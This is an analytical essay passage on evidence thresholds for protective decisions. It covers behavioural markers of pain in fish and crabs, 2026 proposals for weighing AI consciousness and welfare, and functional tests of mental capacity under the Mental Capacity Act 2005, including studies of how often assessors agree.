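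Adding more tests with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not help, because their combined ratio is still 1. But markers that are each slightly informative can add up. Five independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 5 percent to 29 percent. If the five overlap so much that they amount to one marker, the probability rises only to about 7 percent. Meeting five out of eight criteria could therefore provide a great deal of evidence or almost none, depending on how informative and independent the criteria are.

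### Spinal cords, plants and sleeping people

Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery, biologists at the University of Guelph in Canada, looked for markers that occur without sentience. They collected experiments on four kinds of subject that most scientists assume feel nothing, and found that these subjects can do a surprising amount. The subjects were plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, decerebrate mammals and birds (those whose cerebrum has been surgically removed), and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or otherwise unaware of a stimulus.

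| Response that might suggest pain | Subjects that showed it |
|---|---|
| Crying out, and licking or biting the injured place | Decerebrate rats |
| Reacting less after a painkiller or anaesthetic | Rats with severed spinal cords, given morphine; mimosa plants, sprayed with lidocaine |
| Learning that a signal predicts a shock | Severed spinal cords, decerebrate cats and sleeping people |
| Learning an action that avoids a shock | Rodents with severed spinal cords, which learned to hold up a hind leg and then learned faster with the other leg |
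| Responding differently according to need | Decerebrate rats, which consumed more sugar when short of food |

Many of the findings cited as evidence of pain in fish are of these kinds. Fish react to injury, react less after painkillers and learn to avoid places where they received shocks. Mason and Lavery conclude that a sceptic could accept all of this and still hold that a fish may "be no more sentient than a potato". They add that responses equally consistent with a lack of awareness have little or no value as evidence of pain, however many of them an animal shows.

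The challenge depends on some assumptions, which its proponents admit. One is that mammals and birds need a cerebrum to be conscious. Another is that if a person can do something while unaware of the stimulus, an animal that is never aware of anything could do it too.

Even if both assumptions are right, the experiments show less than the potato comparison suggests. A decerebrate rat that licks its wound proves that an animal can lick a wound without feeling pain, but this does not make the likelihood ratio 1. People can have a fever without having malaria, but a fever is still evidence of malaria because it is more common among people who have it. To know how strong the evidence from wound-licking is, researchers would need to know how common it is among intact animals that feel nothing, and nobody has identified such animals with certainty. Decerebrate rats are also a poor guide to what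 an animal that had never been sentient would do, because the circuits that make them lick a wound evolved in animals that do feel pain.

Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, defend the eight criteria partly by saying that they know of no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, tend a wound flexibly or seek out painkillers in sophisticated ways. An animal might have evolved an unconscious way of doing any one of these things, but they think it less likely that an animal could do all of them without sentience. Several weak markers together are stronger evidence than one to the extent that they are independent, and some of the criteria are not independent.

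They also tightened their criterion on learning. Critics had noted that people can probably learn unconsciously to associate a signal with a shock that overlaps it in time, so the amended version no longer counts this. It gives extra weight to three harder kinds of learning: learning an action, learning that a signal has reversed its meaning, and learning to link two events separated by a gap. But Mason and Lavery cite examples of all three in subjects that supposedly feel nothing, so the amended criterion still admits some of the evidence it was meant to exclude. Spinal cords learned an action, decerebrate cats slowly learned a reversal, and decerebrate guinea pigs and sleeping people linked events across a gap.

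### Doubts about fish and crabs

The neuroscientist Brian Key, one of the 2024 sceptics, is the best-known opponent of the idea that fish feel pain. He and others argued that consciousness requires the six-layered cortex that mammals have and fish lack. Mason and Lavery reply that this argument would also rule out consciousness in birds, and that nobody knows whether six layers are necessary. Key and a colleague later proposed working out which sequence of neural functions produces experience, then looking for circuits in other species that could carry it out. This is a better plan, but researchers can check such a theory only against people, who can report what they feel.

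Key's argument therefore has the same weakness as the tests he criticises. A person who refuses to act on an unvalidated behavioral test cannot consistently use an unvalidated brain test to conclude that fish feel nothing. Mason and Lavery counted 43 responses to one of Key's articles and found that 83 percent took no firm position on whether fish can feel pain.

A large literature on sentience does not by itself validate a test for it. The review *A Kettle of Fish* found 470 references to sentience traits in fish in articles from 1990 to 2020, but only 10 came from research that explored whether fish had the trait. Eight of the 10 were positive and two were inconclusive. Nearly all the other references assumed that fish had the trait, which is what the sceptics want someone to demonstrate.

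The evidence on crustaceans, which Elwood (2025) describes in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, is also mixed. In 2008 he and his colleagues brushed one antenna of each of 144 prawns with an anaesthetic or water. They then brushed the antenna with an irritant or water, pinched it, or did nothing further. Prawns treated with irritants groomed and rubbed the antenna, but less so if they had received the anaesthetic. Two years later, Puri and Faulkes tried a similar procedure on three other species and found no extra grooming or rubbing. Elwood thinks their samples of 17 to 24 animals were too small to detect it, and he notes that they used a different acid. Both criticisms are reasonable, although Elwood co-wrote the study in dispute.

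Scientists also tend to give failed tests less weight than successful ones. Early reviewers had counted the morphine experiments on crabs as evidence of pain. In 2024 Elwood and Barr injected acetic acid into crabs' legs. The crabs rubbed the leg, held it off the ground and sometimes shed it, but morphine made no difference to these behaviours. Elwood admits that the result might weaken the case for pain. He also argues that crabs may control pain without opioids, and he has no doubt that people would have cited a positive result as evidence of pain.

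If a positive result on a test would raise the probability of the fact, a negative result must lower it, at least a little. This is because the probability before the test is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Elwood's point about opioids is a good reason for a negative result to lower the probability only slightly, but it also means a positive result would have been weaker evidence than the early reviewers thought.

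Crump and colleagues report that in all their reviews of octopuses, crabs, insects and their relatives, the evidence never indicated, on balance, that an animal failed a criterion. They suggest that journals may be reluctant to publish negative results, or that the animals may really be sentient. A sceptic can add that the criteria may be too easy to meet. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that a nematode worm with fewer than 400 neurons meets three of them, enough for "substantial evidence" on the published scale. Irvine takes this as a reason to distrust the scale, and Kristin Andrews as a reason to think that nematodes may be sentient. The criteria cannot settle which of them is right without a worm whose sentience is already known.

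### How far precaution answers the charge

Defenders of the criteria reply that a precautionary threshold is meant to allow some false alarms. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, argue that Mason and Lavery's comparison is suited to deciding whether evidence is conclusive. Lawmakers who required every marker to pass it would miss sentient animals while scientists were still collecting evidence. The scale of the possible harm supports their reply. According to the review *Animal sentience*, people farm at least 250 billion decapods a year, and practices such as live boiling probably cause great suffering if the animals are sentient.

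This is a good answer to someone who objects to false alarms as such, but it does not justify using an uninformative test. Accepting more false alarms is worthwhile because it prevents misses, and how many it prevents depends on how well the test separates cases with the property from cases without it. In the example of 1,000 cases, moving from the strict cut-off to the lenient one added about six false alarms for every miss it prevented. Flagging more cases at random would add nine, because nine cases lack the property for every one that has it.

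The defenders also cannot rely on the imbalance between the two errors alone, because it either makes the test unnecessary or leaves the government needing an informative one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and crabs had a 10 percent chance of being sentient before any experiments, the government should protect them without a test. If the chance was 1 percent, it should protect them only if the test results raise that figure enough. The sceptics are right to ask for evidence that the markers are informative, but they ask for too much if they want proof that an animal that meets the criteria is sentient.

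Mason and Lavery favour precaution. They treat fish as sentient in their own work, although they do not think anyone has shown that fish are, and suggest that where a practice risks extreme pain, people should ask "are we sure it is not?" To reassure those who worry about costs, they note that meat production in the European Union did not fall after the Lisbon Treaty recognised animals as sentient in 2009. This may mean that protecting animals costs little, or only that the treaty's wording changed little on farms.

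The complaint about borrowed authority is easier to answer. A government can say openly that it is protecting crabs as a precaution, which the British minister failed to do.

### AI consciousness

Researchers who study animals can start from people, who report their feelings and share ancestors with every other animal. No one has confirmed that any AI system is conscious, so researchers have no known conscious AI on which to try out a test. Crump and colleagues warn against applying their criteria to AI unchanged, because they chose those criteria for creatures that evolved. Many AI systems have also learned from human writing, so they can describe pain whether or not they feel any. Three proposals from 2026 respond to this difficulty.

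Mikeda's *When Should We Protect AI?* (June 2026) comes closest to a trigger. Mikeda scores a system on five dimensions: whether it has any experience, whether its states feel good or bad, whether it is aware of its own processing, whether it has a continuing sense of self, and whether it pursues goals. Each dimension has three thresholds with duties attached. At the first threshold for good and bad feelings, for example, developers should avoid activating aversive signals needlessly. At the second, they should monitor the system's welfare, and at the third, they need a strong justification for any use that compromises it.

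Mikeda offers two methods for combining the scores. One counts how many dimensions have passed each threshold. The other arranges the dimensions in stages, and a system with no evidence of experience cannot enter the first stage, however capable it is. An agent with moderately strong evidence of goals and a continuing self, but none of experience, would reach the third of four stages by counting and no stage by the staged method. At the third stage, the staged version requires something like the system's consent before developers modify it. Mikeda recommends the staged method when researchers can inspect a system's architecture and counting when they cannot, so a developer's duties could depend on how much of the system the developer lets others see.

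Mikeda applies the scheme to Replika, a companion chatbot. Replika remembers past conversations, which is enough to pass the first threshold for a continuing self, but Mikeda finds no credible evidence in its architecture that it feels anything. The resulting duties are to document design decisions and to be open with users about the nature of its emotional responses. Both duties are sensible because they protect users, and they would be just as sensible if Replika certainly felt nothing. The heavier duties depend on ratings such as "credible" and "strong" evidence, but Mikeda does not show how much more often a conscious system would earn these ratings than an unconscious one.

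In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (August 2026), McClelland argues that precaution cannot work for AI systems. A precautionary rule takes effect above some probability of sentience, but any estimate for an AI system has such a wide margin of error that nobody can confidently place the system above or below that threshold. He does not expect better measurements to help, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation. He sees a similar problem with proposals to avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, because people disagree about which systems those are. For example, some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not.

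McClelland's argument has limited force, because a wide margin of error matters only if it includes the action probability. If estimates for a system ran from 1 percent to 80 percent, an institution could not tell whether to adopt a measure that is worthwhile above 5 percent. But it could adopt one that is worthwhile above 0.1 percent, since even the lowest estimate is higher than that. Mikeda cites a proposal by the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long to take AI systems into account at a probability of about one in a thousand. That threshold is reasonable for measures so light that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

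McClelland proposes testing for valence instead of consciousness, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks see colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so researchers can rule out colour experience without settling whether sharks are conscious. Similarly, an AI system without valenced states cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland therefore recommends not building systems with such states.

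Researchers might be able to validate this test, at least for ruling out suffering, whereas nobody can validate the one it replaces. But it carries a large risk of false alarms. McClelland admits that on some theories a very large number of machines have valenced states, and he rejects a precautionary rule based on valence partly for that reason. His ban would apply to the same machines. He replies that critics must show why progress in AI would require such states, but a rule that could forbid a whole class of useful systems needs more support than that. The test's results would also be hard to interpret. Researchers have found that language models trade points off against stipulated pain and leave some conversations when given the chance, but a model could have learned this behavior from its training data or be playing a role.

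In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues tried to estimate the missing probabilities. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive: outward behavior, computation, physical cause and effect inside the system, the workings of a living organism, or an organism's dealings with its environment. They list indicators for each level and combine the evidence with a person's confidence in each theory. The resulting probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not a measured range.

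In a simplified example, two people agree that a language model has a 60 percent chance of being conscious if computation is what matters, and almost none if consciousness requires a living body. The first is 80 percent confident that computation is what matters, so she puts the model's chance of being conscious at about 48 percent. The second is 5 percent confident, so he puts it at about 3 percent. No further test of the model's computation could bring them close together, because even certainty that the model performs the right computation would leave the second person at about 5 percent.

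Chandaria and colleagues checked that their method gives sensible answers for a human and a thermostat. This rules out gross mistakes, but almost any plausible theory agrees about those two cases, so the check does little to show which theory is right about the cases in between. The method helps people see exactly where they disagree, but a regulator who set a threshold on its output would mostly be measuring the opinions of whoever entered the numbers.

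### Deciding without probabilities

An institution that cannot agree on a probability might rank cases by the strength of the evidence instead. If an octopus shows every marker that a nautilus shows and several more, people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree to protect the octopus first, provided they think the markers are evidence at all. A ranking is useful when a government has money to protect or study only a few groups. But it does not show how far down the list protection should extend, and it cannot order two cases when each has markers the other lacks. To rank a crab that guards a wound against a chatbot that remembers its conversations, the institution must first decide how much weight to give each marker.

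Measures that impose little burden and can be reversed are more promising. People with quite different estimates can all support them, and can drop them when better evidence arrives. Examples include duties to document a system's design or to avoid pointless aversive signals. Legal or political rights for AI systems do not qualify because they would be hard to withdraw, and Chandaria and colleagues note that they could prevent the intrusive monitoring that keeps such systems safe. McClelland points out that even small burdens add up. They may become large across millions of copies of a system, so the institution should consider the total.

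The institution could also try to be consistent with its past decisions, as in the argument from birds. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, finds the experimental results for the two groups remarkably similar, so a country that protects fish because of such results needs a reason to exclude crabs. But if the markers are uninformative, a government that extends protection from fish to crabs only repeats its mistake. There is hardly any precedent for AI systems, and comparing them with animals relies on the markers that are in doubt.

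### How much validity is enough

The formula for the action probability also gives the minimum quality a test needs for a positive result to justify action. An institution should act when the odds that the fact holds are greater than 1/r, where r is the cost ratio. A positive result multiplies the starting odds, p / (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio, so it justifies action if the likelihood ratio is greater than (1 − p) / (p × r).

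| Probability before the test | Ratio needed if a miss is 20 times as bad | Ratio needed if a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 5 percent | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 1 percent | 4.95 | 24.75 |
| 0.1 percent | 50 | 250 |

Where the figure is below 1, the institution should act even without a positive result, and the test is useful only if a negative result would be strong enough to change that decision. Where it is 1 or higher, sceptics can fairly demand that the test meet it. The figure is modest for a light duty towards an animal that was already a plausible candidate and very high for a heavy duty towards an unlikely one, so it would be a mistake to apply a single standard of validation to every use of a test.

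Researchers can collect evidence about the ratio even though they cannot observe sentience directly. Mason and Lavery propose screening every marker by asking whether their unfeeling subjects show it and whether, in people, it always goes with a reported feeling. In one experiment they suggest, volunteers would have a lever, a button and a switch. One would deliver rewards too faint to notice, another punishments, and the third nothing. If people never learn to prefer the rewarding one, learning a new action may require felt rewards. Some fish would already pass such a test, since trainers have taught goldfish to bump a lever for food and Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops.

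Researchers could also look for the same contrast within one animal. People sometimes fail at a task when experimenters keep them from being aware of the stimulus, by masking it or distracting them. If bees or crabs failed at the same tasks under the same conditions and succeeded otherwise, the pattern would be hard to explain as a reflex, and Crump and colleagues agree that it would be compelling evidence. Until such results exist, Birch's provision for urgent research when an animal shows only one indicator is a sensible use of a weak test, because research costs far less than a ban and could show how much evidence the indicator provides.

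The same experiment would reveal much less about a language model. Engineers can hide information from part of a model and see which abilities disappear, but the results might match the human pattern because the training data contains human writing or because of how the engineers designed the system. Nobody has a good estimate of how often an unconscious model would produce that match, so for now a developer has reason to adopt only protections that would be worthwhile whatever the model scored.

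## The view that the standard should vary with the stakes: mental capacity

How good a test of sentience needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Many philosophers and some English judges similarly hold that a patient should need more mental ability before being allowed to make a dangerous choice than a safe one. Doctors decide every day whether patients can make their own choices, so lawyers have had to work out what this idea would mean in practice, and researchers have been able to measure how often assessors agree.

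### Status, outcome and function

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, distinguished three ways of testing whether someone may make a decision (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, *Risk and Capacity*, 2023).

A status test relies on a category, such as age for voting, and is quick and easy to apply to a whole population. *Mental capacity* (2017) classes the Mental Health Act 1983 as a status test because the Act uses mental illness as a proxy when doctors detain and treat people against their will. The Law Commission thought a status test too unfair and stigmatising for general use.

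An outcome test judges capacity by the choice itself, so anyone whose decision conflicts with conventional values or the assessor's opinion may fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, doctors once applied a version of this test informally by assuming that patients who refused a beneficial treatment were incapable. Patients can pass such a test by agreeing with their doctors, so it doesn't protect anyone who disagrees.

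A functional test assesses how a person makes a decision, in particular whether she can take in the relevant information and use it. It applies to one decision at one time. A man with dementia may be able to decide about an injection but not about selling his house, or he may be able to make a decision in the morning that he can't make at night. A United Nations committee has rejected functional tests, but many countries use them.

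### One refusal under the 2005 Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, uses a functional test. A person is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Others must take practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as incapable, and they may not treat her as incapable "merely because" her decision is unwise.

The Act then lists four abilities: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a decision. A person who lacks any one of them is unable to make the decision. But she lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain causes that inability. If a patient with dementia cannot understand her doctor only because they share no language, she does not lack capacity, since her dementia is not the cause.

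A well-known case from before the Act shows how the parts work together. C, a patient in a high-security hospital, had chronic schizophrenia and believed that he was a world-class surgeon. He refused to have his leg amputated, although the operation might have saved his life, and chose antibiotics, which were riskier. They worked, but he asked a court to forbid the surgeons to amputate if he got worse.

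Under the 2005 Act, an assessor would presume that C had capacity, despite his diagnosis and detention, and then check the four abilities. The court found that C could understand, retain and believe what the doctors had told him, and weigh it to reach a clear choice. He said he would rather "die with two feet than live with one". The Act does not mention belief separately, but a patient who cannot believe a warning can hardly use it. C had an impairment, but it had not taken away any of the four abilities, so the assessor would not need to ask whether it had caused an inability. He would keep the right to refuse, and would have kept it even if the antibiotics had been likely to fail.

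The result would change if C had refused because he thought he could repair the leg himself. He would still understand the surgeons' warning, but his delusion would stop him from using it, which would supply the causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient rather like this, an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat her surgeons' warning but kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She and C refused much the same operation, but a functional test can give different results for them because it assesses how each of them reached the decision.

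Using or weighing information is the hardest ability to assess. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, argues that an assessor cannot simply observe it. If someone hears that a lorry is about to run a red light and steps into the road anyway, an onlooker concludes that he failed to use the warning, because he did not respond to it as he should have. Banner also discusses a patient with chronic depression who refuses the surgery she needs for an ovarian tumour. She understands the facts and can discuss the options, but does not care whether she lives or dies. She seems to pass a checklist of the four abilities, yet many clinicians would hesitate to accept her refusal.

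Standard interviews do not remove this difficulty. The most widely used one, the MacCAT-T, scores how well patients understand, appreciate and reason about a treatment. Ten young women with anorexia scored about as well on it as healthy people, although most meant to go on losing weight and told the researchers that being thin mattered more to them than life.

### More ability for riskier choices

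*Deciding for Others* (1986), by the American philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, makes the best-known case for varying the standard with the stakes. It argues that the standard should depend partly on the expected harms and benefits of the patient's choice. Buchanan and Brock had worked on a presidential commission whose 1982 report said that patients could need less capacity "when little turns on the decision". In 1992 an English judge, Lord Donaldson, said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

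On this view, doctors assess capacity because they care about a patient's welfare as well as her freedom to choose, and they have to balance the two. If only free choice mattered, they would honour any choice she could express. When a choice puts more of her welfare at risk, the balance shifts towards protecting her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the patient to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school, but in the second case it is reasonable to want better odds. Suppose that a patient has a 10 percent chance of choosing against her own interests as she sees them, and that overruling her does 1 unit of harm whether or not she was mistaken. If a mistake would do 5 units of harm, letting her choose has an expected harm of 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit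 from overruling her. If a mistake would do 20 units, the expected harm is 2 units, and overruling her is less harmful. To keep the second decision, she would need enough ability to bring her chance of a mistake below 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that whoever overrules her will choose correctly and that everyone agrees on how bad each outcome is. Either assumption could be wrong, and critics of risk-relative standards mostly attack the second.

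Shipsides and colleagues point out that people who want the standard to rise with risk may mean different things. One version requires more *ability* for a riskier choice, as Lord Donaldson did. Another keeps the required ability fixed but varies the *evidence* needed to find that someone lacks it. A third varies only the *investment* in the assessment, such as the assessor's time or the number of experts.

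The formula for the action probability supports the version about evidence. Here the underlying fact is that the patient cannot make the decision, and the action is handing it to someone else. A miss leaves the decision with a patient who cannot make it, and a false alarm takes it from one who can. If a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm, someone else should decide once the probability of incapacity passes 20 percent. If a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 80 percent. A person can accept this and still think that the same amount of understanding is enough for every decision.

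### Able to consent but unable to refuse

If the required level of competence depends on the risk of the choice, a patient might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accepted this, holding that an otherwise healthy person needs only minimal competence to agree to a safe, life-saving procedure but the highest level to refuse it.

Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, think this misunderstands what competence is. They criticise the three-level scale that James Drane proposed in 1985. On Drane's scale, a patient offered a safe and beneficial treatment need only be aware of her situation and agree. Where the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment risky, she must understand the options. If her choice is dangerous and seems irrational, she must also give reasons that connect the medical facts with her values, and those reasons must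 not be "purely private or idiosyncratic".

Culver and Gert imagine a depressed doctor who refuses treatment for a condition that is disabling but does not threaten his life. He understands his options as well as his own doctors do, so he is competent on Drane's scale. Then the condition becomes life-threatening, though nothing about his mind changes. He now needs hardly any understanding to be competent to accept treatment, but if he refuses and gives no reason that others find acceptable, he is incompetent. In another of their examples, two doctors agree completely about what a patient understands but disagree about his competence, because they disagree about whether his symptoms are dangerous.

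This is a serious objection if capacity is a trait, like eyesight. Defenders of the sliding scale reply that a standard of capacity settles who decides and does not measure a trait. Buchanan and Brock wrote that the function of a judgment of competence is to separate people whose decisions others must respect from people who need a surrogate. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) say that competent people can consent and so waive their claims against interference, whereas others may make certain decisions for people who are not competent. Somebody has to choose how much ability a person needs to count as competent. An airline can likewise require more flying hours for a larger plane without supposing that pilots lose skill when they switch to it.

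The reply explains well why the standard could differ between two decisions, such as whether to have a blood test and whether to have heart surgery. It is less convincing as a reason for the standard to differ between accepting and refusing the same treatment. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair observed that anyone making that choice has to weigh the consequences of both options, so it is odd to say that accepting takes much less ability. A higher standard for refusal must therefore be meant to protect the patient from the consequences of refusing.

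Culver and Gert would openly overrule even a competent patient if her refusal would lead to death or serious, permanent injury and would benefit nobody, including her. One of their cases is a severely depressed man who understands that electroconvulsive therapy would probably help him but refuses it, along with all food, because he wants to die. They ask what he could do to demonstrate his competence while still refusing. If he could do nothing, his doctors are judging his decision rather than his ability to make it.

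We can check any sliding scale by asking whether some people could meet its standard while making the dangerous choice. If nobody could, the standard is no longer a test of ability. C could have met a demanding standard of understanding, but on Drane's top level the result would have depended on whether the assessor thought his wish to keep both feet was too idiosyncratic.

Culver and Gert's own proposal has a similar weakness, because someone must judge whether a patient has an adequate reason. They count a reason as adequate if a significant group of competent people regards it that way. This rule protects a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that it would protect a dialysis patient who finds life unbearable, since people disagree about how much suffering is enough.

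A low standard for consent is also risky. *Mental capacity* describes a woman with severe depression who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy because she had heard it might kill her and thought she deserved to die. She had made the choice her doctors wanted, and an assessor who required only awareness and agreement would have accepted it. Her doctors instead treated her under the Mental Health Act, which has its own safeguards.

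### How the Act takes account of risk

The 2005 Act does not require more ability for a riskier choice. The Law Commission considered the idea in 1993 and came to doubt it. It thought that some decisions give patients more to understand, but that understanding the information "in broad terms" should be enough in every case.

The Commission did expect the evidence required to vary with the stakes. Under the Act, incapacity must be proved in court on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, and in 1993 the Commission believed that courts already applied this standard more strictly when the consequences were graver. In 2008 the House of Lords ended that practice in a case about taking a child from its parents. Lady Hale held that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof, and Lord Hoffmann added that there is only one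 civil standard. Judges in the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases, have followed them.

A judge who applies this standard uses a 50 percent probability threshold for every decision, as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, which is rarely true for a particular patient. The advantage is that the judge doesn't have to decide how bad it would be for the patient to die compared with living after an operation she did not want.

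Shipsides and colleagues argue that risk still enters the assessment in other ways. First, it affects what a person must understand, which under the Act includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. They compare two men recovering from head injuries who want to make the same kind of risky investment. The first would invest a tiny part of his savings and the second nearly all of his. The second man must understand what he would lose, what care he may need in future, what it would cost and how he would pay for it. Even if the men have identical abilities, the first may have capacity and the second may not. A patient who is offered a treatment must understand the consequences of both accepting and refusing it, so the standard is the same whichever she chooses.

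This neatly answers the objection about consent and refusal, but only when riskier decisions are also more complicated, as Shipsides and colleagues acknowledge. C's decision was extremely risky, yet he could explain it in one sentence. A complicated choice between two mild drugs might be harder for a patient than a simple choice between life and death.

Risk also affects how thoroughly an assessor should investigate capacity. In *Arskaya v Ukraine*, a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment and died. The European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had breached his right to life, because the doctors had accepted his refusals without asking whether he had capacity. Extra investigation is easier to defend than a higher standard, because a second opinion is more useful when a mistake would do more harm, and seeking one does not favor either conclusion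 about the patient's capacity.

Finally, most assessments never reach a court. Section 5 of the Act protects carers and clinicians from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether a person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that she does and that they are acting in her best interests. Shipsides and colleagues think that a fairly low threshold for reasonable belief is inevitable in an emergency where treatment would save a life. They say that the Act has no sliding scale of evidence, which is right about court proceedings, but outside court, a threshold that drops when a life is at stake is very close to a sliding scale.

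### How often assessors agree

Researchers who study agreement between assessors usually report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two assessors each find 90 percent of patients capable but judge at random, they will still agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, agreement of 82 percent would give a kappa of 0, and 91 percent would give 0.5.

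In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997), five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 29 patients and 16 healthy older people and judged each person's capacity to consent, without knowing who had the disease. They agreed almost completely about the healthy people, but they agreed about the patients little more often than would be expected by chance.

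In a second study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), Marson's team asked five physicians to judge each person under five specific legal standards before giving their own opinion. Agreement in those opinions was much higher than in the first study. This may be partly because about half of the patients had moderate Alzheimer's disease and some may have been easier to judge. Agreement also varied by standard, averaging 84 percent on whether the patient had expressed a choice but only 67 percent on whether she appreciated its consequences.

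Psychiatrists disagree similarly about whether people have the capacity to consent to research. Five psychiatrists watched 555 interviews with 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, who were asked about appointing someone to decide for them and about joining two imaginary trials, one of a drug and one of brain surgery. Some pairs of psychiatrists barely agreed (a kappa of 0.17), while others agreed fairly well (0.64).

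| Assessors and people assessed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five physicians, 16 healthy older people (Marson et al., 1997) | 98% | 1.00 |
| Five physicians, 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease (same study) | 56% | 0.14 |
| Five physicians using legal standards, 21 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease (Marson et al., 2000) | 76% | 0.48 |
| Five psychiatrists, 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, consent to research | not given | 0.40 to 0.45 |
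| Clinicians, 40 patients | not given | 0.76 |

The study in the last row had a more encouraging result. It also found that the patients the assessors disagreed about scored between those they agreed had capacity and those they agreed lacked it on tests of capacity. Assessors thus seem to agree about clear cases and disagree about people near the threshold, for whom an assessment matters most.

Ward staff can also overlook incapacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) reports on 195 patients on a Swiss medical ward, 38 of whom were set aside because they were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist judged 14 of the remaining 157 incapable. The sensitivity and specificity figures imply that experienced clinicians identified 8 of those 14, plus 5 patients the psychiatrist considered capable, while a questionnaire identified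 only 5 of the 14, plus 12 patients the psychiatrist considered capable.

Courts give reasons for their conclusions, so researchers can study what they rely on. Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, analysed 131 published judgments from England and Wales and sorted the reasons for finding capacity or incapacity into nine categories. Two of the researchers independently sorted 138 passages from 12 of the judgments, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63. This figure measures how consistently they classified the courts' reasons, not how far judges or doctors agree about whether a person has capacity.

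The same team also found that in 42 percent of the passages, the reason was not explicitly tied to any of the Act's four abilities. The most common reason was whether the person could appreciate that the information applied to her, although the Act's drafters had deliberately left out the word "appreciation". Courts sometimes treated appreciation as part of understanding and sometimes as part of using or weighing information. The physicians in the second Marson study also agreed least about appreciation. In an earlier study of 40 disputes in the Court of Protection, Kane and colleagues found that experts or other professionals had disagreed about capacity in 15, and that the judge had departed from the experts' shared view in another 4. Disputes that reach a court are unusually difficult, so these numbers cannot be generalized to ordinary practice.

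### If capacity is a fact, and if it is a decision

The Act treats capacity as something a person either has or lacks, as a matter of fact. If that is right, whenever two assessors disagree, one of them is wrong. Two assessors who disagree about 24 of 100 patients make at least 24 mistakes in their 200 judgments, an average error rate of at least 12 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because both may also be wrong about patients on whom they agree.

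The remedy would then be better measurement, but there is no independent measure of capacity to check assessments against. Marson's team concluded that physicians' judgment is not a gold standard. Banner notes that researchers calibrate the standard instruments against the judgment of expert clinicians, so agreement with an instrument cannot show that the experts were right. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) write that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with milder impairment, and that only 4 percent of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT-T. Wider use of these tools would probably make assessments more consistent, but finding out whether it made them more accurate would be as hard as finding out whether a marker tracks pain in crabs.

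If capacity is instead a decision about whose choice should prevail, two assessors can agree on exactly what a patient understands and still reach different conclusions, because they differ on how much understanding is enough. Neither is mistaken about the patient, but patients are treated unequally because whether they may refuse surgery depends on who assesses them. A shared threshold would help with this in a way that more research on the patient's mind would not, just as a fixed alcohol limit meant that drivers no longer depended on the differing opinions of police doctors.

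*Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* shows how much the result of a capacity assessment depends on the threshold. Its researchers interviewed 37 people with the disease and scored them on several abilities. Thirty-one fell short on at least one ability when the cut-offs were based on healthy people's scores, but 23 did when the researchers applied cut-offs based on experts' opinions to the same interview scores.

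Both accounts are partly right. In the study of five psychiatrists, some were consistently stricter than others, which is a difference about where to set the threshold. But the same psychiatrist also did not always reach the same verdict when shown an interview again, which is error on either account. A person's abilities are facts that an assessor can get wrong, while the threshold is a choice. A verdict of incapacity depends on both, so disagreement about the verdict does not by itself show whether assessors disagree about the person's abilities or about the threshold.

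Fogal and Schwan (2023) go further in *Ditching decision making capacity* and argue that no adjustment to the standard approach can solve its problems. But doctors who gave up the concept of capacity would still need a rule for deciding whose choice to follow when a patient refuses an amputation.

### Risk estimates and capability thresholds

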